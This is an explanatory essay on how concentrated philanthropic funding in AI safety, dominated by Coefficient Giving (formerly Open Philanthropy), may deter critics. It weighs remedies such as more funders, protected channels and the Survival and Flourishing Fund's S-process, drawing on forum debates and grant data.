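# Can more funders and protected channels free criticism within AI safety?

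## How critics within AI safety came to depend on a few funders

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Universities, government institutes and the companies that build these systems do some of this work. People at independent non-profits or without an employer do the rest, and most of them depend on grants from a small number of donors. Many of these donors and grantees come from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic and social movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible.

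A researcher who thinks that a large donor has backed the wrong projects, or that an AI company with friends in the movement is behaving badly, often has to criticize their own funders or those funders' allies. Criticism made from that position can be called dependent critique. Donors and critics have tried to make it less risky by bringing in more sources of money, so that a single refusal does not end a career, and by protecting critics, for example with anonymity or money set aside for criticism. Whether either approach has changed who can safely dissent depends a good deal on where the money originally comes from.

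### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that the organisation has given away across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

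For AI safety alone, the handiest count is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of funders kept by a platform on which people post funding proposals in public. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026, with the smaller funders added together:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | No, only under particular calls |
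| OpenAI Foundation (owns a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250m | No |
| Longview Philanthropy (advises wealthy donors) | $60m | $200m | No |
| Macroscopic (a Swiss non-profit) | $30m | $100m | No |
| Astralis Foundation (pools money from a dozen or more donors) | Not given | $100m | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (long funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn) | $35m | $64m | Yes |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | $138m | Five of the seven |

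By these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both percentages are rough, because the list counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, and it omits unpublished grants. The fall to 54% also depends heavily on including the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had still not published a list of the AI grants it described in June. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is about 62%. Moskovitz's money also reaches the field through other funders. Manifund records him as the source of $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and as a backer of Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funders.

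The last column matters as much as the dollar amounts. Funders that take general applications account for only about 8% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving runs some open calls, including for training programmes and founders of new organisations, but it finds most of its grantees through its own research. Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. For much of the money, then, a stranger cannot simply apply, because someone at the fund has to think of them first and have a good opinion of them.

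Individual grants have also become very large. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI systems, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It is hard to see who would replace such large grants, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire main round in 2026 recommended $63 million, split among 115 grants. None of this is evidence that Epoch or Redwood has kept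 quiet about anything.

A month before it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures were "currently a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and that other funders could correct their blind spots. It said it had been slow, for example, to see that technical safety work was becoming more valuable, and was glad that a separate fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some in the meantime. It also admitted that Good Ventures passes over some projects that its own advisers think outstanding. Some conservative policy groups, for instance, may be a poor fit. It said many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another funder can release about a dollar from Good Ventures.

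This is a real concession, though a narrower one than it may look. The reasons in the post are about reach, political positioning and missed opportunities. The effect of concentration on people who might want to criticise Open Philanthropy does not come up. The help on offer is also of a particular kind, since the organisation invited anyone giving at least $250,000 a year to take its advice, and was already advising more than 20 individual donors. A new donor who follows the old donor's recommendations adds to the budget without adding a second opinion. (In fairness, Coefficient Giving also welcomed advisers who work independently of it, Longview among them.)

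New donors have been slow to arrive. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been around for a long time, and that AI's fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors. The autumn list includes some new commitments, such as €50 million over three to seven years from the German investor Jan Beckers, and many people expect large donations from the staff of AI companies. For most of the field's history, however, a critic looking for a second funder has had very few options.

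### Silence without a threat

This arrangement can keep people quiet without anyone making threats. Ozzie Gooen, who worked on evaluating effective altruism projects and had done some grantmaking, explained why in an early 2023 forum post about who in and around the movement feels uncomfortable criticising whom.

He began with the example of an employee in an ordinary office, who has little to gain from telling management what it does badly and may see roughly a 3% chance that the boss will resent it. The employee may never find out about any resentment, because it affects a later decision that is explained by some other reason.

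Grants create the same kind of dependence, but grantees have fewer alternatives. An employee who falls out with one firm can go to another. Gooen's impression was that effective altruism had only a few funders and that their opinions were highly correlated, so upsetting one of them could feel like a lifetime ban from the whole field. The similarity of their opinions does more damage than their small number, because funders who ask each other's advice and agree on what good work looks like will tend to turn down the same people, even without a blacklist.

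Refusals make the problem worse because they reveal so little. Funders rarely say publicly that an organisation is bad; they just don't fund it. Someone who publishes a harsh critique in March and loses a grant in June can't tell whether the cause was the critique, a weak proposal or a full budget. Open Philanthropy has said that it turns down most proposals for a wide variety of reasons and that most outside guesses about those reasons are wrong. That may well be true, but it also means that a funder that didn't retaliate can't prove it. Other people deciding whether to speak can't tell an innocent refusal from a vindictive one either, and know only that a critic didn't get a grant.

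Friendship can also discourage criticism. Gooen noticed that the people best placed to evaluate AI safety and other long-term projects are social peers of the people they would evaluate, and go to the same conferences. A blunt public review may lose the reviewer a friend even if it loses them no money, and that friend may sit on a grant committee next year. Gooen knew many of the funders personally and respected most of them, but they still made him nervous. He attributed this mostly to the situation they were all in.

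If he is right, the criticism that reaches the public is a skewed sample. The people with the most useful things to say keep quiet because they have the most to lose, so the vocal critics are more often outsiders who know less. A funder who reads only public criticism could conclude in good faith that people feel free to speak and that the critics' arguments are weak.

All of this rests on anecdote, as Gooen acknowledged. He drew on his own experience, introspection, some management books and a few hasty polls of his Twitter followers, which he called very biased. He wasn't trying to show that the problem was severe, and one early reader of his draft didn't believe that discomfort was a problem at all. A blogger who regularly attacks the movement's ideas replied that its members were more tolerant than other communities, because they read the attacks to the end and kept inviting the blogger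 to conferences, but added that critics in other positions might have a different experience. Most of the people at issue are in a different position, because they rely on the movement for their salaries. Gooen wanted proper surveys of which groups feel able to criticise which others. Without them, his post offers a plausible account of how silence would come about but doesn't show how much of it there is.

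### The quarrel over *Democratising Risk*

The matter had already become a public dispute at the end of 2021, when two early-career researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, published a paper on existential risk, the study of dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous method and relied on what they called the techno-utopian approach, a set of assumptions about technology and human potential that others might not share. The paper drew less attention than the accompanying note, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), which described what it had been like to write the paper.

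The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and the authors had picked about half of them because they expected disagreement. Many reviewers, the authors said, behaved in an exemplary way. Others accused the two of bad intentions, and some tried to stop publication, largely for fear that the paper would offend important funders. Senior scholars told the authors privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They considered publishing anonymously but decided against it. Afterwards a number of people thanked them privately and asked not to be named.

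They did not claim that any funder had threatened them, and they wrote of the scholars' fears, "We don’t know if these concerns are warranted." They argued that a field is already unfree if people in it act on such fears, whatever the funders would really have done. Their proposals included breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and paying for critical work, and people have been trying roughly the same remedies since.

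The funders answered warmly in the comment thread. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to find money for in-depth criticism. Another grantmaker promised that such a paper would not count as a "black mark" in any of his funding decisions. Someone replying on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned the authors did not speak for it, and the head of EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, said that he too wanted to fund critiques. Somebody about to start work at Open Philanthropy argued that one author's institute, at Oxford, had received steady grants from Open Philanthropy and was unlikely to lose them over one paper. The other author's institute, at Cambridge, seemed to have received nothing from it since 2015, so it had no grants to lose.

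Cremer largely agreed with this. She wrote that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff supported it, and that the senior scholars had never given her a convincing reason for their fear. But they had acted on that fear anyway, and they had influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding. The most important lesson of the exchange seems to be that a funder can sincerely welcome criticism while people further down the hierarchy still suppress it on the funder's behalf, without being asked.

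Leaders' promises not to retaliate don't easily reassure those people. The later post *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* (2023) explains that such promises are hard to trust when few deep critiques seem to win funding and the grantmakers appear to share a background and a set of opinions. The same doubt applies to Open Philanthropy's claim that it funds people who disagree with it.

Other commenters thought the paper deserved its bad reception. One of them, who went by Rubi, called it poorly argued and far too broad, and said it dismissed differential technological development (slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones) without setting out the case for it. Rubi agreed that it would be a terrible sign if people lost funding for criticizing the ruling view, but thought it proper for them to lose it for criticizing badly. Cremer replied that the paper was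 meant to list open questions rather than settle them, and that orthodox papers never had to answer every counterargument.

Rubi's distinction is sound in principle but very hard to apply, because the person who has to tell a bad critique from an unwelcome one is usually the person it criticises. Two commenters in the thread under *Democratising Risk* discussed whether having more funders would help, and in effect disagreed about how closely one funder's refusal predicts the next one's. The first thought it would help somewhat, since a string of refusals from funders who don't defer to each other is better evidence that the work is weak. But funders who agree too closely amount to one funder, and if they agree on nothing, some end up paying for work that others consider harmful. The second was more hopeful, arguing that even funders with similar views are unlikely to all drop someone for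 annoying one particular individual.

### What a critic stands to lose

A little arithmetic makes that disagreement easier to handle. Let p be the chance that a funder withdraws because of the criticism, r the chance that the critic then finds replacement funding, and B the budget at stake. Then

expected cost of criticism = p × (1 − r) × B

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has a budget of $200,000 and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of losing it, so p = 0.2. With no other funder, r = 0 and the expected cost is $40,000. With an even chance of replacing the money, r = 0.5 and the expected cost drops to $20,000. If other funders exist but share the first one's opinion, so that r is only 0.1, the expected cost is $36,000, just $4,000 less than with no other funder.

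Three funders are nearly enough to reach r = 0.5 if they decide separately. If each has a one-in-five chance of saying yes, r = 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Ten funders who copy the first one add almost nothing to r.

The p in the formula is the critic's own estimate, so fear can deter criticism even without any retaliation. Even Gooen's 3%, with no replacement funding, comes to an expected loss of $6,000 on the same budget, which is a lot for a forum post that pays nothing. B is larger for the head of an institute, who has to count everybody's salary, and this may help explain why the people who wanted Cremer and Kemp to keep quiet were senior. The formula leaves out lost friends and mentors, so for many people it will underestimate what they stand to lose.

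More funders can work only through r, and only if their decisions are separate. Anonymity and promises work through p, and only if critics believe in them. That gives four things to ask of any remedy:

1. Whose money is it? A fund with its own name and its own staff may still draw on the fortune that the critic is worried about, as Moskovitz's gifts to other funds show.
2. Who can refuse it? If the same few people, or their advisers and friends, can say no at the second funder as well, r stays close to zero however many funds there are.
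3. Can a critic of the funder get it? Statements of welcome are cheap, so the evidence has to be actual people who criticised a funder and then received money, from that funder or from another.
4. Is it enough to live on? A $20,000 grant replaces a tenth of the budget in the example. It will pay for writing the critique but not for the year after it comes out.

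## Four views of what would make dissent affordable

People who have argued about this in public mostly take one of four positions. Some want more funders, and some would rather protect critics directly. Others think the danger is much smaller than people fear, or that money explains only part of the silence. Many hold more than one of these views. For example, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, defended his employer's tolerance of disagreement and, in the same post, wished for several more funders as large as Good Ventures.

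### More funders

This view aims for funder pluralism, in which a project that one funder refuses can get money from others who decide separately. Its main advantage is that critics don't have to rely on a funder's character or promises. A critic who is turned down can apply elsewhere, whether the funder resented the criticism or judged the project fairly but wrongly.

Some of the most persistent advocates of this view worked at Open Philanthropy itself. In August 2023, Open Philanthropy and EA Funds announced that they would separate more clearly. They had shared some staff for years, and EA Funds had relied on Open Philanthropy's money. The head of EA Funds hoped that small and medium-sized projects would rely less on a single funder and that people would become more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which he thought would also benefit Open Philanthropy. Claire Zabel, who explained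 Open Philanthropy's side of the decision, wanted other grantmakers partly to guard against its own blind spots. Making people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy was therefore an explicit aim in 2023, although the 2025 appeal for new donors did not mention the effect on critics.

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to the affected grantees and called relying so heavily on one funder "a structural risk". In the comments, Moskovitz argued that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors, not from any formal control. He said he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board, or enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX started financing a large fund, he had felt that a plurality of funders was finally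 coming, and he became fixated on the subject after FTX collapsed. One commenter replied that two big funders had never been enough.

The reason most relevant to critics came from Muehlhauser, who wrote that some organisations may prefer funders with no past or present connections to particular grantees or AI companies. A group that wants to attack an AI company is an obvious example. Cremer approached the problem from the grantee's side in *EA Structural Reforms*, a list of proposals she circulated among funders after the quarrel over *Democratising Risk*. She wanted every institution in the movement to halve its reliance on the movement's money within five years, because it would then have to convince outsiders that its work was good and relevant. Each institution would also gain some funders with no stake in the movement's internal quarrels.

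This works only if the new funders decide separately, and the people in these discussions disagreed about what that takes. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that in AI safety it usually advises other donors rather than pooling their money, so each donor makes the final decision. But one participant in the 2024 discussion doubted that a new donor who used Open Philanthropy's staff could ever be confident that the staff were ignoring Moskovitz's reputation and preferences, and thought such a donor should set up a separate institution. Another found this too pessimistic, arguing that many think tanks start with one funder, later advise several, and eventually acquire their own reputation.

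Muehlhauser's best evidence of independence was that the other donors whom Open Philanthropy advised declined most of its recommendations. A commenter who had dealt with its staff for years concluded more gloomily from this that a project Good Ventures won't support will usually go unfunded. He admitted that he was guessing and wouldn't be very surprised if 60% of such referrals ended in a grant. Muehlhauser replied that in one area, policy groups on the political right, the shortage was of good projects, not money. Both men have a point. A critic needs a second funder who is independent enough to ignore the first one's opinion and who also wants to fund the critic's work, and independence doesn't guarantee that interest.

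A more mundane obstacle is that finding new donors costs money, and organisations that live from one grant to the next have the least to spend on it, even though they have the strongest reason to diversify. Another commenter in the 2024 discussion observed that a charity typically gets a grant of, say, $200,000 for work that costs $200,000, which leaves nothing for finding its next supporter. Growing businesses, by the commenter's estimate, may put 20% to 60% of their costs into sales and marketing.

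### Protecting the critic

A protected channel lets people criticise without risking their funding. It might offer anonymity, money reserved for critics, or a funder's promise not to retaliate. The argument for such channels is that new funders can take offence as easily as existing ones, and critics who need an income can't wait ten years for enough new funders to appear.

Many of the proposals go back to the comments on *Democratising Risk*. One reader admitted that depending on somebody's money would change his own behaviour and asked how to avoid this. He suggested tenure, funders who would pay for attacks on other funders, a statement from Open Philanthropy that it would fund good work it disagreed with, and a prediction market on which current opinions would turn out to be wrong. He also suggested an anonymous survey of the movement's academics to find out whether they all held some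 view that none of them dared to express. The survey wouldn't free anyone to speak, but it would show how much people were holding back, which nobody knew at the time.

Other readers refined these ideas. One wanted to pay people for red teaming, or deliberately looking for flaws in a plan, arguing that money can partly make up for the friends and standing critics lose. Another preferred small grants with little scrutiny and little prestige, since people adjust their opinions less to win a grant of little value.

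One reader objected to the proposed statement from Open Philanthropy, asking why a funder should pay for work towards a goal that it thinks unimportant or even harmful. The reader suggested a narrower promise instead: a funder would say publicly that it will consider people on equal terms even if they have criticised it. This is probably the best idea in the thread, because it turns Rubi's distinction between bad critiques and unwelcome ones into a rule. The funder can still turn down work that it thinks is bad, as long as the criticism itself doesn't count against the applicant.

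Someone else proposed that a set percentage of the funding for any research area should go to critical work in that area. The proposer immediately acknowledged that in science it can be hard to tell which work criticises a field and which builds on it.

Cremer wrote her list because several funders had replied that they wanted to support criticism. The reforms she felt fairly sure about included a scheme to give whistle-blowers legal, financial and social support, and she wanted someone to work full time on putting such ideas into practice. She was less sure about a "counter foundation", which would pay independent people for critical reporting, investigative journalism and research into the movement and other philanthropies. It would have its own donations and a minimum size tied to the movement's other grants, for example at least one researcher or one grant programme. Without that minimum,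 funders could cut the budget after an especially embarrassing year. Cremer gave almost no reasons for her proposals, and said she would write the reasons out only if she got a clear signal that it was worth her time.

ConcernedEAs, the anonymous group that wrote *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, took up the idea of a counter foundation in 2023 and wanted it set up within twelve months, though they too marked it as one of their less certain ideas. They also wanted institutions to recruit known critics and offer them, for example, a year of funding to write at length. That would give critics much more support than a prize, but it leaves open how they would support themselves after the year ends.

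ConcernedEAs thought the movement was very good at hearing shallow critiques, meaning proposals for technical adjustments such as rating one charitable programme 12% higher. They thought it was bad at hearing deep critiques, which suggest that something is fundamentally wrong with the movement or challenge its prominent people and their ideas. They said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that deep critique doesn't damage a person's career, funding or social life. A costly signal is an act that a funder would be unlikely to perform without meaning it, such as paying a known opponent for a year.

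Several readers objected that somebody still has to decide which critics deserve the money. One couldn't think of any movement that would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt. Another asked for an example of a good deep critique that had got too little attention. Someone else pointed to an essay that had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires before FTX collapsed, which makes this objection weaker than it may have seemed.

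Donors can be blamed for how others use their money, even when they don't control it. Moskovitz said he had once proposed endowing a separate grantmaker so that he could tell people he didn't control its choices. His team told him this was naive, because the public would hold him responsible anyway. His example was a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but people in the city still blamed him, and a public clarification helped only a little. A donor who expects to be held responsible for everything a counter foundation publishes will find it hard not to interfere.

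### The problem is overstated

People may stay quiet mainly because of a mistaken fear that funders would punish criticism. If so, new institutions are an expensive response, and every retelling of the danger makes the fear worse. One commenter on *Democratising Risk* complained that people kept treating concerns that could be real as if they were.

Muehlhauser made the fullest case from inside a funder, in a late 2024 post meant to correct what he saw as misconceptions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with the basic premises of its work on global catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI poses risks on that scale. He said its grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes pushed for nearly opposite policies, and he thought it was fine and normal for them to disagree with Open Philanthropy too.

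He said just as plainly that he believed the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks and taking inadequate precautions, and that their whistle-blowers deserved celebration and protection. Several grantees regularly criticised those companies in official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees, but he thought this happened "too infrequently". His statements are about as clear a sign as an officer of Open Philanthropy could give that researchers don't please the funder by staying quiet about AI companies.

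When readers doubted Muehlhauser, he posted a list of examples that a colleague had collected, and called it a convenience sample. One reader asked about a journalist from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, believing that Future Perfect had cared about staying financially independent of Open Philanthropy. The colleague checked again and found that two Future Perfect journalists were on the list by mistake, since Open Philanthropy hadn't funded Future Perfect. Correcting the mistake removed only two names, but a sceptic would expect to find such names there, since people who don't take a funder's money can say what they like about its friends.

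Muehlhauser's evidence also doesn't show whether grantees can safely criticise the funder itself. Somebody who doubts that AI is dangerous disagrees with Open Philanthropy's ideas, and somebody who attacks an AI company criticises a third party, but neither has to criticise the funder. The commenter with long experience of Open Philanthropy's staff accepted that it was happy to work with its harsh critics. But his "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that public criticism of Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. He gave no example, and Muehlhauser, who answered only some of his points, didn't respond to this one.

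Moskovitz's comments that year give some support to each side. He argued with his critics in public and at length, which, as one reader pointed out, the main donor to most movements would never have considered doing. He also accepted one critic's account that his decisions had a chilling effect on people at Open Philanthropy, said he hadn't intended it, and promised to try to reduce it. He wanted more say over his grants, partly because he was tired of discovering that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. That isn't a threat to critics, but it means his personal reactions can affect a grant.

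The best witness from outside is David Thorstad, the philosopher and blogger who vouched for the movement's tolerance under Gooen's post. He tracks where readers of his blog, then called *Ineffective Altruism* and now *Reflective Altruism*, come from, and found that many, perhaps most, were effective altruists. If anything, they preferred his denser, more rigorous criticisms to the lighter ones. He compared the movement favourably with other communities, including highly educated ones, and had said the same to another public critic the day before. But he had also met pushback and sometimes been frightened, he couldn't rule out a sanction in future, and he sometimes had to change how he spoke in order to be heard.

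The usual reply, which follows from Gooen's post, is that the people who speak up have the least to lose. Another commenter on the post, who has a philosophy doctorate and has often criticised parts of the movement, added that colleagues who argue with a funder can mislead it too. They mostly agree with the funder, so they feel safe disputing details, while people with more important disagreements say nothing. He had talked to many people who didn't find longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority) particularly plausible but had decided, rationally he thought, that it wasn't smart to say so.

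That reply is persuasive but a little too convenient. If we take silence as proof of fear and dismiss any criticism as coming from people who were safe anyway, no evidence could count in the funders' favour. The useful cases are those in which someone relied on a funder's money, criticised that funder anyway, and then applied for more.

### Money is only part of it

Ten new donors could each hire a grantmaker. If those grantmakers have read the same essays, trust the same friends and worry about the same dangers, they can decide separately and still turn down the same person, without anyone passing on a warning or holding a grudge. Similarly, a critic with a secure salary may still not want to embarrass a former housemate.

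ConcernedEAs emphasized the grantmakers' shared background and the close social ties between funders and leading scholars. Anyone who admitted heretical views to one funder should therefore expect the others to hear about it. Many members also get their career, social life and sense of identity from the movement, and a grant from elsewhere replaces only the career.

The bluntest version comes from a commenter called sapphire, in October 2024, under a post titled *Criticism is sanctified in EA, but, like any intervention, criticism needs to pay rent*. Sapphire thought the movement had been far too trusting of its leaders and funders, and too hard on people such as Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. As evidence, sapphire pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy and a major influence on the movement's AI policy, is married to the sister of Dario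 Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic. The marriage is a real conflict of interest for anyone who judges grants to Anthropic's critics, but it doesn't show that any such grant was refused because of it. Sapphire also wrote that Moskovitz and his wife control almost all of the movement's institutions, which goes too far. Moskovitz has a great deal of influence as the dominant funder, but there are other funders, and he doesn't run the organisations he funds.

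Another forum commenter compared Open Philanthropy to a dictator whose clothes people praise without being told to. The commenter argued that a controlling funder needn't punish any particular opinion, because people guess what it would like. Someone who was around in 2022 replied that this seemed very wrong from experience, though things might have been different a year earlier or in other social circles. Both may be right about the people they knew, which is a reason to look for better evidence than their recollections.

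A pseudonymous critic who replied to ConcernedEAs gave the most direct testimony that money isn't the only thing discouraging open criticism. They had written about an intimate side of the movement's culture, in a way that could affect the standing of prominent people, and didn't think decentralising the movement would have led them to use their real name. They also warned against reading too much into pseudonyms. Critics may use them because they fear retaliation, rightly or wrongly, or because this community, unlike most, takes unsigned criticism seriously, so they lose little by withholding their names.

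People who hold this view tend to want different people making funding decisions more than they want additional donors. Cremer proposed that the movement make its funding decisions collectively within five years. It would begin with small pots of money in a safe area, where subject experts and randomly chosen members would weigh the arguments in public and vote. In parallel, a random sample of members would review an existing committee's decisions. ConcernedEAs wanted grantmakers with heretical views, and tentatively suggested distributing part of the money by lottery after someone had removed the worst proposals. A lottery appeals to critics because the draw can't penalize them for offending anyone. The group also wanted more people in ordinary jobs with employment rights, and fewer living on grants as independent researchers.

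Opponents read much of this as a request that effective altruists stop thinking like effective altruists. One philosopher in the comments suspected that the group had assumed its critiques were good and the movement's resistance closed-minded, when the critiques might be bad. If the shared beliefs are mostly right, ten funders who turn down the same proposal have all decided well. We therefore can't tell from the number of refusals whether the proposal was bad or the funders were closed-minded.

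### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions of fact. The first is whether new funders decide independently of older ones. A separate name and bank account are weak evidence of independence, and even a different decision may only reflect a different budget. The evidence is stronger when a new funder backs someone an older funder has dropped, without having asked the older funder's advice.

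People also disagree about whether dissenters have found replacement funding. The amount and the delay matter as much as whether they found any. Someone who loses $200,000 in January and receives $30,000 in November has found another funder but has still had to look for another job.

Protected criticism might still not change decisions. ConcernedEAs valued criticism contests but feared that leaders would point to them as proof that something was being done. They suggested that an organisation commissioning research should announce beforehand how it would respond to a range of possible findings. This test would be hard to fake, because the organisation could no longer dismiss the criticism as unimportant after reading it.

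Finally, they disagree about whether silence comes from money at all. An anonymous survey could help if it included questions about why people keep quiet and where their income comes from. A high level of fear wouldn't show that funders retaliate, since people can fear funders who never do. Muehlhauser could be entirely right about Open Philanthropy's conduct, and Cremer could still be right that people were censoring themselves because of the organization.

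| View | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More funders | People who lose money after speaking out soon get a similar amount from a funder that didn't consult the first | Other funders refuse the same people, or offer them far less |
| Protecting the critic | Protected people raise serious points they had held back, and a funder changes a grant or a rule because of them | Protection brings out mostly small complaints, or decisions stay as they were |
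| The problem is overstated | Grantees criticise their own funder by name and keep winning grants about as often as before | Refusals rise after such criticism although the work is no worse, or surveys find that many grantees hold back |
| Money is only part of it | People with secure incomes keep quiet too, and new donors' funds choose the same projects as the old ones | People speak up once their income is safe, and funds run by members of the same circle support those whom others refused |

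If a critic loses a funder and quickly finds another, that fits both the view that more funders would help and the view that criticism was never very risky. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the first funder withdrew because of the criticism, and funders seldom explain their refusals.

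## Do many judges make up for few donors? The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the largest AI safety funder that takes general applications. Its rounds grew from about $2 million in late 2019 to almost $35 million in 2025, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. For most of that time it depended on one man, the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund publishes how much each group of its judges gave to each successful applicant. Outsiders can use this record to test whether critics need many donors, or whether one donor is enough if he lets enough people with different opinions give his money away and any of them can say yes.

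### How a judge's opinion becomes a grant

The fund calls its judges recommenders and its method the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. According to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed the S-process with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure.

Before any recommender considers them, applicants usually need a speculation grant, which is an advance from one of a group of people called speculators. Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses the speculators, some of whom are anonymous. A recommender can consider an applicant without a speculation grant but rarely does. In its 2026 guidance, the fund said that over 95% of evaluated applications had received one.

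Each recommender then draws a curve for an applicant, called a marginal utility function. It shows how much good the next dollar would do once the applicant already has a given amount. The curve normally slopes downwards, because the first dollars pay for the most useful things. Suppose a recommender has $160,000 to allocate and likes two projects, A and B. If x and y are the amounts they have already received, in thousands of dollars, the recommender might enter

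value of A's next dollar = 10 − x/20

value of B's next dollar = 5 − y/40

A gets the first $100,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than B's. After that, the recommender keeps the two values equal by giving B two dollars for every dollar it gives A. A ends up with $120,000 and B with $40,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 4 points.

Tallinn draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much he values letting that person direct his next dollar. Software then hands out an imaginary budget a little at a time. Tallinn's curves determine which recommender's turn it is, and that recommender's curves determine which applicant gets the money. The recommenders argue about the resulting table of grants in meetings and revise their curves, and the software runs the simulation again.

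At the end Tallinn can adjust the amounts himself, and he can also fund things the process didn't endorse. In late 2023 Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have received $223,000 under the recommenders' figures, but Tallinn had already decided to give it $1 million, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported.

The feature of the S-process that matters most to critics is that one judge's dislike doesn't cancel another's enthusiasm. Most committees don't work like this. If a committee averages scores, a project that gets 10 points from one of twelve judges and none from the others averages 0.83, and loses to a project that every judge gives 2. Under the S-process, the one enthusiastic judge can fund the project, up to the limit of the money Tallinn entrusts to them.

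Suppose that each of twelve judges, deciding separately, has a one-in-five chance of wanting to fund a critic. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. But all twelve are spending Tallinn's money, so the critic's chance of finding replacement funding here is

r = q × 0.93

where q is the chance that Tallinn lets such a grant through. For someone who has only offended Open Philanthropy, q may be close to 1. For someone who has offended Tallinn it might be 0.3, which makes r about 0.28, and adding a thousand judges couldn't raise it above 0.3.

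### What twelve judges did in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended $34.33 million, all of it from Tallinn. Nine of the twelve recommenders let the fund name them. The other three, two on the Main track and one on the Freedom track, stayed anonymous. The Freedom track is for work on preventing AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness track is for work on using AI to empower the disempowered. Recommenders could, and often did, fund applicants outside their own track.

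| Track | Judges | Expected budget | Recommended | Average per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6–12m | $14.97m | $2.5m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4m | $13.99m | $4.7m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4m | $1.80m | $0.6m |
| Simulated average of all twelve | none | not given | $3.58m | |

So the recommenders had very unequal influence. Three on the Freedom track directed almost as much money as six on the Main track, and nearly eight times as much as the three on the Fairness track. Tallinn's weights and final adjustments determined how much each recommender's opinion counted.

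The last row is a nice control. For that part of the budget the software averaged the twelve judges' curves with equal weight and treated the result as one more recommender. Its choices look very different from those of the individual tracks:

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
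| AI Safety Camp (trains new researchers) | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI (a technical research group) | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations the fund listed, 30 got all their money from a single track, and only nine got something from all three. Twenty-eight, including AI Safety Camp, got nothing from the Main track. A fund with only the Main track's judges might well have rejected some of them.

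These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they show who paid and not what each judge thought. Once the Freedom track has given a group $1.5 million, every judge has less reason to give it more, so a Main track judge who likes the group may sensibly spend the money elsewhere.

The grants that judges publicly opposed are better evidence. The fund lets judges disendorse a grant and marks it with an asterisk for each objector, up to two. In 2025, two of the 88 grants carried a mark. At least two judges disendorsed Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and it still received a recommendation of $667,000. Neither marked applicant is known for criticising funders, but Ovelle Bio's case shows that a judge's open opposition doesn't always stop a grant.

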